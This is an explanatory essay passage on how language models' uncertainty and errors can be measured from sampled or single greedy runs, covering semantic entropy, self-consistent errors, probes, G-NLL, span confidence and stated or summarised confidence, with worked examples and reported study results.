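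Measuring disagreement between samples takes more computation for long texts. SelfCheckGPT needs 20 extra passages and, with eight sentences in a typical passage, about 160 comparisons. The biography method needs 18 new answers per claim, or nearly 130 for a biography with seven claims, plus the calls that extract the claims and write the questions. This extra computation is one reason researchers train small probes to predict semantic entropy from the network's internal activity in a single run.

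### When nobody is wrong

Samples can also disagree because the question has several right answers, as with the primes below 6, or because it is ambiguous. "Which team won the World Cup in 2015?" has at least three correct answers: New Zealand in rugby, Australia in cricket and the United States in women's football. A model that reliably gives the right winner for each sport could still split its samples three ways because the question doesn't specify the sport. In other cases the sources conflict, as they do about Mother Teresa's date of birth. A split between the two dates would reflect the evidence fairly well, and the single date from greedy decoding would be more misleading.

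Uncertainty is called aleatoric when it comes from the question or the data, and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues don't try to separate the two, so semantic entropy gives one number for both. Most questions in their datasets have one accepted answer, so samples that disagree are rarely both right. The AUROC would probably be lower on the vaguer questions that people often ask chatbots.

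A user can sometimes find the cause of the disagreement by making the question more specific and sampling again. If the answers were split among three teams, but all ten new samples name New Zealand after the user adds the word "rugby", the wording caused the disagreement. If the answers still name different teams, the model probably lacks the fact.

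## What if every sample gives the same wrong answer?

Comparing samples can't expose a mistake that a model makes every time. Greedy decoding then hides little or nothing, because someone who read all the samples would be as misled as someone who read only the greedy answer.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls wrong answers that repeat across samples self-consistent errors. The more common they are, the fewer of a model's errors we can blame on deterministic decoding.

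### Counting repeated mistakes

Tan and colleagues took one greedy answer to each question and drew 15 more at *T* = 0.5. When the greedy answer was wrong, they called the error self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same thing and inconsistent if at least one differed. They compared meanings by two-way entailment, as in semantic entropy, and used Llama 3.1 70B to mark the answers. In a manual review of 300 marks, a human disagreed with one.

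The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Five of the nine instruct models were from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four were from the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 families (1 to 70 billion). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of all errors as model size increased.

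*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a looser criterion and found a more mixed pattern. It counted a wrong answer as a "delusion" if the model's samples agreed on it more than they did, on average, on the model's right answers. The table gives errors as a percentage of all questions. Natural Questions is a set of questions from Google searches.

| Model | TriviaQA: all errors | TriviaQA: high-agreement errors | Natural Questions: all errors | Natural Questions: high-agreement errors |
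| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 5.8 | 45.3 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4 | 9.2 | 39.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8 | 12.8 | 61.8 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.7 | 10.4 | 49.2 | 10.7 |

High-agreement errors were more common in the larger Llama model but less common in the larger Qwen model. The comparison is imperfect because the threshold differs between models and the two Llama models come from different releases. Still, it suggests that whether these errors become more common with size may depend on how a developer trains the model.

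### How detectors cope

Tan and colleagues then tested several error detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they built one test set in which all the errors were self-consistent and another in which all were inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the eight combinations of model and dataset. The probe in the last row is a small network trained on answers labeled right or wrong to predict errors from the model's internal activity.

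| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability of the greedy answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The failure of semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which 15 samples agreed, then computed semantic entropy from ten samples at the same temperature, so it was bound to be close to zero. If it is exactly zero for every error, the AUROC is half the share of right answers that also have zero entropy, because ties count as half. It then can't exceed 0.5, and a score of 0.46 would mean that the samples agreed completely on 92% of the right answers. (Two of the eight scores are slightly above 0.5, so the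 measured entropy can't have been exactly zero for every error.)

The lower scores of the other detectors are better evidence, since the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't refer to token probabilities or internal activity. The probe did best, but it too scored lower on these errors in every combination.

### Agreement at a low temperature

Sampling at *T* = 0.5 creates some of the agreement that the definition requires. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 80% at *T* = 1 and a single rival has the other 20%. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between them, from 4 to 16, so the leading answer's share rises to 94%. The chance that all 15 samples give that answer is then

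$$\left(\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2}\right)^{15} \approx 0.40$$

At *T* = 1 it is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. The table gives the same calculation for other splits between two answers.

| Share of the leading answer at *T* = 1 | All 15 samples agree at *T* = 0.5 | All 15 samples agree at *T* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 40% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 83% | 21% |
| 95% | 96% | 46% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 86% |

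The effect is stronger when the remaining probability is divided among several rivals. If four rivals have 5% each instead of one having 20%, all 15 samples agree 79% of the time at *T* = 0.5. This mistake is still unlikely when the favourite is weak. With the 45/30/25 split, 15 samples at *T* = 0.5 would all be A only about once in 4,500 tries.

Some self-consistent errors may therefore hide a spread of answers that the same number of samples at *T* = 1 would probably reveal. They also don't necessarily mean the model is miscalibrated. If a calibrated model gives one answer a 90% probability and its only rival 10%, about 83 of every 100 errors would count as self-consistent at *T* = 0.5, compared with 21 at *T* = 1.

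The trend with model size has the same weakness. Suppose the typical probability of a model's most likely answer, when wrong, rose from 70% to 80% as models grew. The chance of 15 matching samples at *T* = 0.5 would then rise fivefold. The number of self-consistent errors could stay level while errors overall became rarer, even though a rival answer still had a fifth of the probability.

Some spread may have remained, judging by the token-probability scores of Tan and colleagues. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of these scores on self-consistent errors was 0.63 on SciQ and 0.62 on TriviaQA, so the wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than the right ones, even though the samples agreed on them. For the two Qwen models, the AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.55, close to guessing. Counting the same errors again at *T* = 1 would show how many remain self-consistent.

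### Confident errors at *T* = 1

A different experiment did sample at *T* = 1 and still found many confident errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers to questions that a model could answer correctly. They accepted a question only if the model answered it correctly all six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at *T* = 0.5. Then they put a short passage before the question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, which contains deliberate typos, a weaker student called Bob answers test questions.

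Some answers changed from right to wrong. Mistral-Instruct, for example, had correctly named Scholastic as a publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but after the child's introduction it named J.K. Rowling, the author. The first token of that answer had a probability of 99%, and the semantic entropy of ten samples at *T* = 1 was practically zero.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. When they repeated the semantic-entropy test for Mistral at a lower temperature (*T* = 0.5), more errors counted as certain. Lowering the temperature adds apparently confident errors, but it doesn't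 create all of them.

Calling some of these cases "certain" overstates the model's confidence. In one test of the Mistral base model, the threshold for the first token's probability was only 50%, so up to half the probability could be spread across other tokens. The evidence is stronger for the instruct version, where about a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of 90% or more.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the odd introductions caused the problem by using prompts that resemble ordinary requests, such as an instruction to answer clearly and stick to verifiable facts. With ten of these prompts, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 11% of the questions they had previously answered correctly every time. Across a wider set of 56 prompts, high-certainty errors made up 9% to 43% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty.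 The models therefore probably make such errors on under 5% of the questions they can otherwise answer.

In these cases, rewording the prompt can reveal doubt that repeated sampling misses. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* compared the high-certainty errors under the child's introduction with those under Bob's. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, only 7% to 27% of the questions that produced such an error under either introduction did so under both. Simhi and colleagues emphasise that this overlap is larger than chance would produce, so the errors aren't just noise. But for at least 73% of these questions, the other introduction changed the answer or made the model less certain of it.

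### Between agreement and disagreement

A wrong answer can dominate the samples without appearing in all of them. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues sorted TriviaQA questions by drawing 30 answers to each at *T* = 1. Their classes accounted for 96% of the errors of one Mistral instruct model:

| Class | What the 30 samples contain |
| --- | --- |
| Refuses to answer | A refusal in at least half |
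| Consistently correct | The right answer in at least half |
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer in at least half |
| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer, each at least 5 times, with counts no more than 5 apart |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers |

Orgad and colleagues' standard for "consistently incorrect" is much weaker than Tan and colleagues' requirement. A model that gives the same wrong answer in 16 of 30 samples and the right one in the other 14 would meet Orgad and colleagues' standard, and would also count as having two competing answers. They therefore divide the class according to whether the right answer ever appears. In 30 samples, an answer with a 10% share would appear at least once about 96% of the time, and one with a 2% share about 45% of the time.

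When the right answer appears among the samples but a wrong one is more common, a majority vote would usually keep the wrong one. Orgad and colleagues instead used a probe to choose among the 30 samples, which raised accuracy substantially on such questions, by 30 to 40 points in the best cases. If none of the samples contains the right answer, no method of choosing among them can help.

They also tried to predict the class from the model's internal activity during a single greedy answer. The AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90 for "many answers" but only 0.59 to 0.67 for "consistently incorrect". This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that repeated errors are harder to distinguish from right answers, even inside the network.

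### Newer models

Studies from 2026 found similar errors in newer models, although they used different definitions. Ding's GPT-4.1 samples came from *T* = 1, so they avoid the problem with *T* = 0.5. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who tried the question got a confident error, meaning at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were right. For the smaller GPT-4.1 models, the figure was 8% to 15%. The participants wrote their own prompts, so these errors persisted through some rewording, unlike most of those in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. But each question had only two or three participants on average, and part of the agreement came from the position of the answer options.

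Althoubi concludes that reasoning concentrates errors, based on how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. Suppose a model gives five wrong answers to a problem, three of them 12 and the other two 15. Four of the ten possible pairs match (three pairs of 12s and one pair of 15s), so the chance that two wrong answers match is 40%. When Althoubi switched reasoning on, the average chance across the MATH-500 problems rose from 38% to 51% for Qwen3-8B and from 30% to 49% for Qwen3-32B. It rose on all five benchmarks for both models.

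Reasoning also makes errors rarer, which could distort the comparison by leaving only the hardest problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two errors in each mode. The chance of a match still rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems, typically by about 12 percentage points. Meanwhile, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. As with the larger models in Tan and colleagues' study, errors were fewer but more alike. The samples were drawn at *T* = 0.6, so the percentages would probably be lower at *T* = 1.

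Consistency can also mean that a model applies a concept in the same way across related tasks. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models more consistent in this sense tend to be more vulnerable to known mistakes.

### Asking a second model

If one model repeats a mistake, a different model may not make it. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. *HACK* compared Mistral, Llama and Gemma in pairs, using questions that both models could answer, and found a similarly small overlap in their wrong answers. The similarity scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means identical sets.

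The 9.6% figure is useful in practice because it means the second model usually wouldn't repeat the mistake with the same consistency. The two models' errors may still be correlated. For example, if Llama made self-consistent errors on 3% of all questions, 9.6% would be more than three times the rate expected if the errors were independent. The figure also doesn't show how often Llama was right on the other 90.4%, since it could have been wrong in another way.

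Tan and colleagues used this difference between models to build a better detector, the cross-model probe. A second model reads the question and the greedy answer, and a probe trained on its internal activity produces an error score. The detector combines this with the score from the original model's own probe:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second}}$$

They chose the weight λ that worked best on a separate set of marked answers. On self-consistent errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset. When the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it rose from 0.75 to 0.83. The second model only has to read one answer, so this takes less compute than drawing ten or more new samples, but it requires marked training data and access to the models' internal activity.

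The choice of second model gives a clue to why the method works. For SciQ answers from Qwen2.5 7B, whose own probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors, the results were:

| Second model | Its probe alone | Combined score | Best weight λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

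Even the small models helped a little, and the one from another family helped more, which supports the idea that different models miss different errors. Size made a larger difference. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best weighting gave the original model's probe zero weight, so the gain came from having a more capable model check the answer.

Cross-model checks may become less useful as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong option more often if both are accurate overall or come from the same developer. In Ding's exploratory comparison, at least the two smaller pairs of GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than their overall preferences would predict.

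*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. But forecasters who all give a 70% chance to something that then doesn't happen share a large error without sharing a false belief, so the correlation could be much lower for questions with settled answers.

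### Where repeated errors come from

Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training as possible causes, but they didn't test either. Xu and colleagues tested the first idea with synthetic data and found that high-confidence errors became more common when more of the training data was false, and also when the false statements agreed with each other.

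False texts are more likely to mislead a model when they agree with each other. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, and 40% of the texts about it say so. If the other 60% all say 1931, a model that reproduces these proportions will favour 1931, and greedy decoding will output that year every time. If that 60% is instead split evenly among six wrong years, each year has only 10%, and the model will favour 1932.

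However, misconceptions that are common on the web should affect many models, because developers train them on much of the same text. The small overlaps that Tan and colleagues and *HACK* found suggest that many repeated errors have a cause specific to one model. Misconceptions also can't easily explain why Mistral-Instruct named the right publisher under one prompt and the author under another.

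Later training could make a model repeat whichever answer it favours because, as described earlier, rewarding only correct answers pushes probability towards that answer, whether or not it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and grading also reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. That would explain why a model guesses instead of saying it doesn't know, but not why it gives the same answer each time.

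*HACK* found that certainty was a poorer guide to errors in instruct models than in base models, which fits this explanation. But later training can't be the only cause, because the base models in *HACK* also made confident errors and, as noted earlier, a difference in training can't explain Althoubi's results.

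## Can a single deterministic run show its own uncertainty?

A single greedy run can show much of a model's uncertainty, but mainly to someone who can see the model's probabilities as well as its text. In the 45/30/25 example, the text shows only "A", but the network computes all three probabilities before greedy decoding picks A. A program that saves them can report 45% for A, 30% for B and 25% for C.

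The program has to save the probabilities for *T* = 1. If it calculated them after applying the temperature, every printed token would have a probability of 100% at temperature zero.

For longer answers, the saved probabilities cover only the path that greedy decoding took. In the X, Y, Z example, it chooses a and then X. The program can save the probabilities of a, b and c, and those of X, Y and Z after a (50%, 30% and 20%). It can't save the probabilities of what would have followed b or c, because the network never computed them. Someone inspecting this run would see that the model was uncertain, but would probably take X for the most likely answer, when Z has an overall probability of 59.5%.

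### The probability of the printed text

The simplest numerical signal of uncertainty is the probability of the whole greedy text, which is the product of its token probabilities. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue that this number has as good a theoretical basis as entropy, which takes more compute to estimate.

Their argument uses scoring rules, which penalise a set of probabilities according to what then happens. Suppose we draw one text at random from the model. The logarithmic score charges minus the logarithm of that text's probability, and the average charge over many draws is the entropy. The zero-one score charges 1 if the draw is anything other than the model's most probable text *y*\*, and nothing if it is *y*\*. The average charge is then

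$$1 - p(y^*)$$

For the 45/30/25 split this is 0.55. Entropy depends on every text the model could produce, so researchers have to estimate it from samples, but the zero-one measure depends on only one text. Aichberger and colleagues use −ln *p*(*y*\*) instead of 1 − *p*(*y*\*), which ranks questions in the same order. Finding *y*\* exactly is still impractical, so they use the greedy text in its place and call the result G-NLL:

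$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_t \ln\Bigl(\max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the text so far. G-NLL is −ln 0.45, or 0.80, for answer A. It is 1.61 for the greedy text "a X", compared with 1.16 for "b Z", the most probable text.

Calibration is another argument for this measure. If a calibrated model gives one-token answers, 1 − *p*(*y*\*) is exactly the chance that the greedy answer is wrong. Entropy is not, because it also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other answers. If A has a probability of 45% and five rivals have 11% each, the entropy is 1.57 nats instead of 1.07, but A is still wrong 55% of the time.

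Aichberger and colleagues tested six models on trivia, elementary mathematics and questions from Google searches. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best method that used ten samples, semantic entropy computed by counting answers. G-NLL came first in 13 of 18 comparisons, but in none of the three for the instruct version of Llama 3.1 70B. The gain in accuracy is small, so the main advantage of G-NLL is that it doesn't require generating extra text. On TriviaQA, the probability of the greedy text was also a much better guide than the probability of a single random sample, and beam search improved on it only slightly.

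The signal is much less reliable in some other tasks. Hashimoto and colleagues measured how well the probability of the greedy text identified poor outputs from three models. The table gives prediction–rejection ratios, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| German–English translation (Comet score) | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
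| News summaries (AlignScore) | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | −0.11 | −0.31 | −0.27 |

The negative scores for programming mean that the more probable programs tended to be worse. Someone who used the signal to decide which programs to check would have done better choosing at random.

### When a choice of words looks like doubt

A token's probability reflects uncertainty about both the fact and the wording. Suppose a model names the capital of France in a full sentence. At four points it could easily have used another word, so the token it chose at each one has a probability of 70%, while "Paris" has 99%. The whole sentence has a probability of 0.7⁴ × 0.99, or about 24%, which gives a G-NLL of 1.44. Answer A, which a calibrated model would get wrong more often than right, has a G-NLL of only 0.80, so G-NLL would rank the Paris answer as more uncertain.

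Semantic entropy avoids this problem by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that G-NLL ignores meaning, and that a version based on the most probable group of texts would again need several samples. In their results, with a language model marking the answers, G-NLL's average AUROC over the six models fell from 0.72 for short phrases to 0.62 for full sentences. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell almost as much, from 0.71 to 0.61, so variation in wording probably isn't the main reason for the drop.

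Another way to stop long texts from looking doubtful is to average over the tokens. Perplexity, which *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) lists among the single-text measures, does this:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide a single doubtful fact. If a sentence has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, its perplexity is 1.01. If one of those tokens is instead a year with a probability of 30%, the perplexity rises only to 1.07.

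Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, look for the weakest point in the text instead. They average the token probabilities within each word, so that a word split into many tokens doesn't count for more, and call the result *q*. Then they average *q* over every pair of neighbouring words and keep the lowest pair:

$$R = -\ln\,\min_k \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}$$

Suppose a model writes "The bridge opened in 1931", and the five words have confidences of 0.95, 0.99, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.60. The adjacent pair with the lowest average confidence is "in 1931", with an average of 0.785 and a score of 0.24.

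Pairing the words keeps one rare but correct word from triggering a false alarm, but it also limits how much one doubtful fact can raise the score. If the word before the year has a confidence near 1, the pair's average can't fall much below 0.5, however improbable the year is, so the score can't go much above 0.69. Two doubtful words in a row can raise it far higher. Many factual errors are a single wrong year or number, so this limit could matter.

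Lowest Span Confidence had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.89 on greedy answers to TriviaQA from four instruct models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For Llama 2 it scored 0.83, compared with 0.80 for semantic entropy. Qiao and colleagues also tested it on sampled answers, using three model families, three temperatures (0.2, 0.7 and 1) and three random seeds. The average AUROC over these 27 settings was 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Using only the least probable token gave 0.74.

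The way answers were marked may have inflated some of the results. In one version, an answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference was at least 0.5. A correct ten-word sentence that contains a two-word reference answer scores only 0.33, so it counts as wrong. Longer answers also contain more word pairs, which gives them more chances to include one with low confidence. Lowest Span Confidence could therefore score well partly by picking out long answers. This would also help explain why perplexity did worse than guessing for Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 on two datasets of questions about supplied passages.

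The scores were much lower on text that people had marked for factual errors. Lowest Span Confidence had an AUROC of 0.59 on 899 responses from the RAGTruth collection and 0.60 on 847 open-ended responses from FELM. It still beat perplexity, which scored 0.47 and 0.57. On FELM, measures that use the full distribution at each token did better, at 0.63 and 0.65. In that test, though, the models were scoring text they hadn't written, which isn't quite the same as scoring their own greedy output.

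Wording can distort the measure. In one RAGTruth case, a response about baking hard-boiled eggs gave an oven temperature and time, although the source passages mentioned no oven. The least confident pair of words was "Based on", so the score reflected the choice of opening phrase and missed the invented instructions. The measure worked as intended in another case, where a response said that France "opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War" but the source described India's opposition to American involvement. The least confident pair was "opposed Indian", and the score was among the highest in the collection.

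A user also has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a warning. Qiao and colleagues chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to others. Average accuracy, with right and wrong answers weighted equally, was 69% for Lowest Span Confidence and 64% for semantic entropy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The time saved is clearer. For 100 prompts, generating one answer each took 11.2 seconds. Generating seven each took 30.7 seconds, or 55.8 seconds in total with loading and running the model that compares their meanings. But Qiao and colleagues tested only a version of G-NLL divided by length, not the form that Aichberger and colleagues recommend, so their results can't show which of the two measures is better for inspecting one run.

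### Reading the spread from internal activity

A probe can estimate the spread without using token probabilities at all. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), by Kossen and colleagues, trains a small classifier on the network's hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes inside itself at each token. Building one takes a batch of questions. For each question, the researchers sample several answers, compute the semantic entropy and, as *ShED-HD* (2025) describes, label it high or low by comparing it with a threshold. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

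$$P(\text{high entropy}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

predicts the label from the hidden state *h*. The training questions need no marked answers, because the target is the model's disagreement with itself. Once trained, the probe needs only one run, and its own calculation is trivial. *SEReDeEP* (2025) puts the loss of precision at about 10% compared with sampling.

Kossen and colleagues found that such a probe can predict semantic entropy from the last token of the question, before the decoder has picked any tokens. The temperature therefore can't have affected the probe's prediction. This is direct evidence that the network carries information about the spread of its possible answers, whether or not the decoding is greedy.

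A probe that predicts semantic entropy misses the same errors that semantic entropy misses. If a model would repeat the same mistake in every sample, its entropy is low, so even a perfect probe would not flag the mistake. Probes trained on whether answers are right don't have this limit, and Kossen and colleagues report that these probes perform better on questions like those used in training. Tan and colleagues used this second kind, which needs training answers marked right or wrong.

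### Stated confidence

A reader who sees only the text can get a signal of the model's uncertainty if the model states it, for example by adding "75%" to its answer or writing "I'm fairly sure that it's Paris". This takes a few extra tokens and works through any interface. But greedy decoding also picks the stated number token by token. If the model has a 40% chance of writing "90%", a 35% chance of "70%" and a 25% chance of "50%", the greedy reply will contain "90%" every time, so repeating the run would make the confidence look as settled as the answer.

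Asking a model about its own answer gives some information, though less than semantic entropy did in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022) as showing that models can often assess whether they know an answer, while it cites Zhou and colleagues (2024) as finding that models are reluctant to express uncertainty. Hu and Levy (2023) argued that reading probabilities directly from the network is more faithful than asking about them in a prompt.

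Yona and colleagues (2024) proposed testing whether hedging is faithful by comparing how decisive an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. In the 45/30/25 example, "It's A" expresses full confidence in an answer that appears in 45% of samples, a gap of 55 percentage points. If readers take "It's probably A" to mean about 70%, the gap is 25 points. Too much hedging also fails the test, as "It might be A" would if the split were 95/3/2.

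A faithful hedge can still mislead readers about the facts. GPT-4.1 could faithfully have written "almost certainly" before most of its answers to the graduate-level science questions, but about half of those answers were wrong.

### Can a model summarise its own answers?

A model that hedges a single answer still leaves out the alternatives. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked whether a model can describe its whole answer distribution in one reply, such as "most likely Paris, but it could also be Toulouse or Marseille". They tested 20 open models using a metric they call SelfReflect.

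The metric measures how well a summary can replace the samples. The researchers draw 50 answers from the model at *T* = 1. Then they take another sampled answer, hide one word and ask a second model, the judge, to predict it. The judge makes one prediction after reading the 50 answers and another after reading only the summary. The score is the distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities, averaged over hidden words, 50 test answers and 1,000 questions per dataset. A score of zero would mean the summary was as useful to the judge as the samples.

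Suppose the hidden word is the answer in the 45/30/25 example. After reading the samples, an ideal judge would give A 45%, B 30% and C 25%. After reading a summary that only mentions A, it might give A 100%. If all wrong words count as equally far from the right one, the distance between the two predictions is 0.55. A summary that gave A 50%, B 30% and C 20% would reduce the distance to 0.05.

Kirchhof and colleagues tested the metric on summaries of known quality. In 94% of cases, it scored a complete summary higher than one that left out some possibilities or details, while a language model asked to rate the summaries did so in 48%. In 95% of cases where the samples contained several answers, the metric scored a hedged summary higher than one that gave only the most common answer. Its agreement with human raters was nearly as high as their agreement with each other.

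They then compared three kinds of single reply. The first was the ordinary greedy answer. For the second, they asked the model to summarise all the possible answers, and for the third, they asked it to reason about the possibilities first. They also tried a method that takes several runs, in which the model summarises 10 or 20 of its own sampled answers. The table gives SelfReflect scores multiplied by 1,000, and lower scores are better. The second column gives the share of questions on which the model always gives the same answer.

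| Model | Same answer every time | Greedy answer | Asked for all options | Asked to reason first | Shown 10 samples | Shown 20 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7% | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Phi-4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |

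Asking a model to reason about its options made the summary worse than a plain greedy answer for 13 of the 16 models in this part of the test. The four models outside this part were reasoning models, including QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill, and all four did worse than the greedy answer when asked for the possibilities.

The greedy answer does so well partly because it is the best possible summary whenever the model always gives the same answer. For Qwen2.5 72B, the samples contained more than one answer on 46% of questions, and the greedy reply left out the others. But when this model reasoned about its options, on 36% of questions it listed several possibilities although its samples agreed on one. A reader would then think the model's answers vary more than they do.

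Showing the model its own samples worked much better. With 20 samples, every model except the smallest Qwen improved on its greedy answer, including all four reasoning models. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summaries of its samples scored 88, slightly better than the 90 for human-written summaries of the same kind (lower is better). Most of these models can therefore describe the spread of their answers once they have seen samples of them. Generation took 4.5 seconds with 20 samples, compared with 1.6 seconds for a greedy answer.

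This is puzzling because Kossen and colleagues' probes can estimate semantic entropy from a single run. The probes may succeed partly because their task is easier. They only classify the spread as high or low, while a summary has to list the alternatives and weigh them. But prompting also failed to distinguish settled questions from divided ones, which is close to what the probes do. The network seems to contain information about the spread that doesn't reach the text.

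The summaries also contained the correct answer more often. On Natural Questions, a language model judged that 76.0% of the summaries based on samples included it, compared with 71.3% of greedy answers. This doesn't necessarily make the summaries more accurate, because a reply that names three candidates has three chances to include the right one. SelfReflect has a similar weakness. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that a reply listing 50 sampled answers would probably score very well, even though readers wouldn't want such a list.

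### Printing a distribution at temperature zero

A reply produced by greedy decoding can contain several answers. A model can print "A 45%, B 30%, C 25%" as a single deterministic text if those are the most probable tokens. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of output on nine open models. They gave each model a description of a traveller, a departure airport and a list of 300 American airports, and asked for the probability of each destination.

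The models could still print a distribution at temperature zero. Over 20 runs at each temperature, Llama 3.3 70B gave some probability to 32 destinations for flights from Indianapolis at *T* = 0.2 and to 27 at *T* = 0. The runs at zero weren't all identical because of small numerical differences in the hardware. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the total was 100 at both temperatures. Lowering the temperature made the printed distribution a little more repeatable but didn't reduce it to one destination.

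Huang and colleagues tested only whether the printed distributions were stable, not whether they matched the model's own answer distribution. Testing the match would require asking the model to name a single destination many times at *T* = 1 and counting the answers, which they considered infeasible at their scale. Even a stable distribution can depend heavily on the choice of model. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models gave the same most likely destination for only 30% of 20 traveller profiles. A choice of destination also has no single right answer, so the percentages describe the variety of suitable answers more than doubt about which one is correct.

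Training might teach a model to state the real spread of its possible answers. Kirchhof and colleagues describe two attempts from 2024. Tianyang Xu and colleagues sampled several answers from a model, had GPT-4 summarise them and trained the model to write such summaries on its own. Yang and colleagues trained a model to mark which of its facts it was uncertain about. Both groups used language models to judge the results, but Kirchhof and colleagues found that such judges can't reliably tell a complete summary from a nearly complete one. None of the 20 models in their own study had this training, so it is unclear how much it would help.

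In training by reward, the scoring rule would matter. Giving a point for each correct answer would not reward accurate probabilities for B and C. The reward could instead subtract a logarithmic penalty, −ln of the probability that the model printed for the correct answer. If A, B and C are right 45%, 30% and 25% of the time, the penalty averages 1.07 when the model prints those percentages and 1.70 when it prints 90%, 5% and 5%. This reward would favour accurate probabilities over overconfident ones, but it would train the model to match how often each answer is correct, which may differ from how often the model samples it.

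### What the interface lets a user see

Someone who runs an open model can save all of these signals, but Qiao and colleagues report that most commercial interfaces don't expose hidden states and return, at most, the log-probabilities of the generated tokens.

| What the user gets | What one run can provide |
| --- | --- |
| Text only | Stated confidence, or a distribution in words |
| Probability of each printed token | G-NLL, perplexity, Lowest Span Confidence |
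| Full distribution at each token | Also the rival tokens and the entropy at each step |
| Hidden states | Also probes for semantic entropy or for errors |

Aichberger and colleagues wrote in 2024 that modern interfaces typically expose token probabilities. A more cautious claim is that interfaces expose token probabilities at most, so a user has to check the particular model. Some interfaces give only the few most probable tokens at each step, which is enough to show B and C but not a large number of less probable alternatives.

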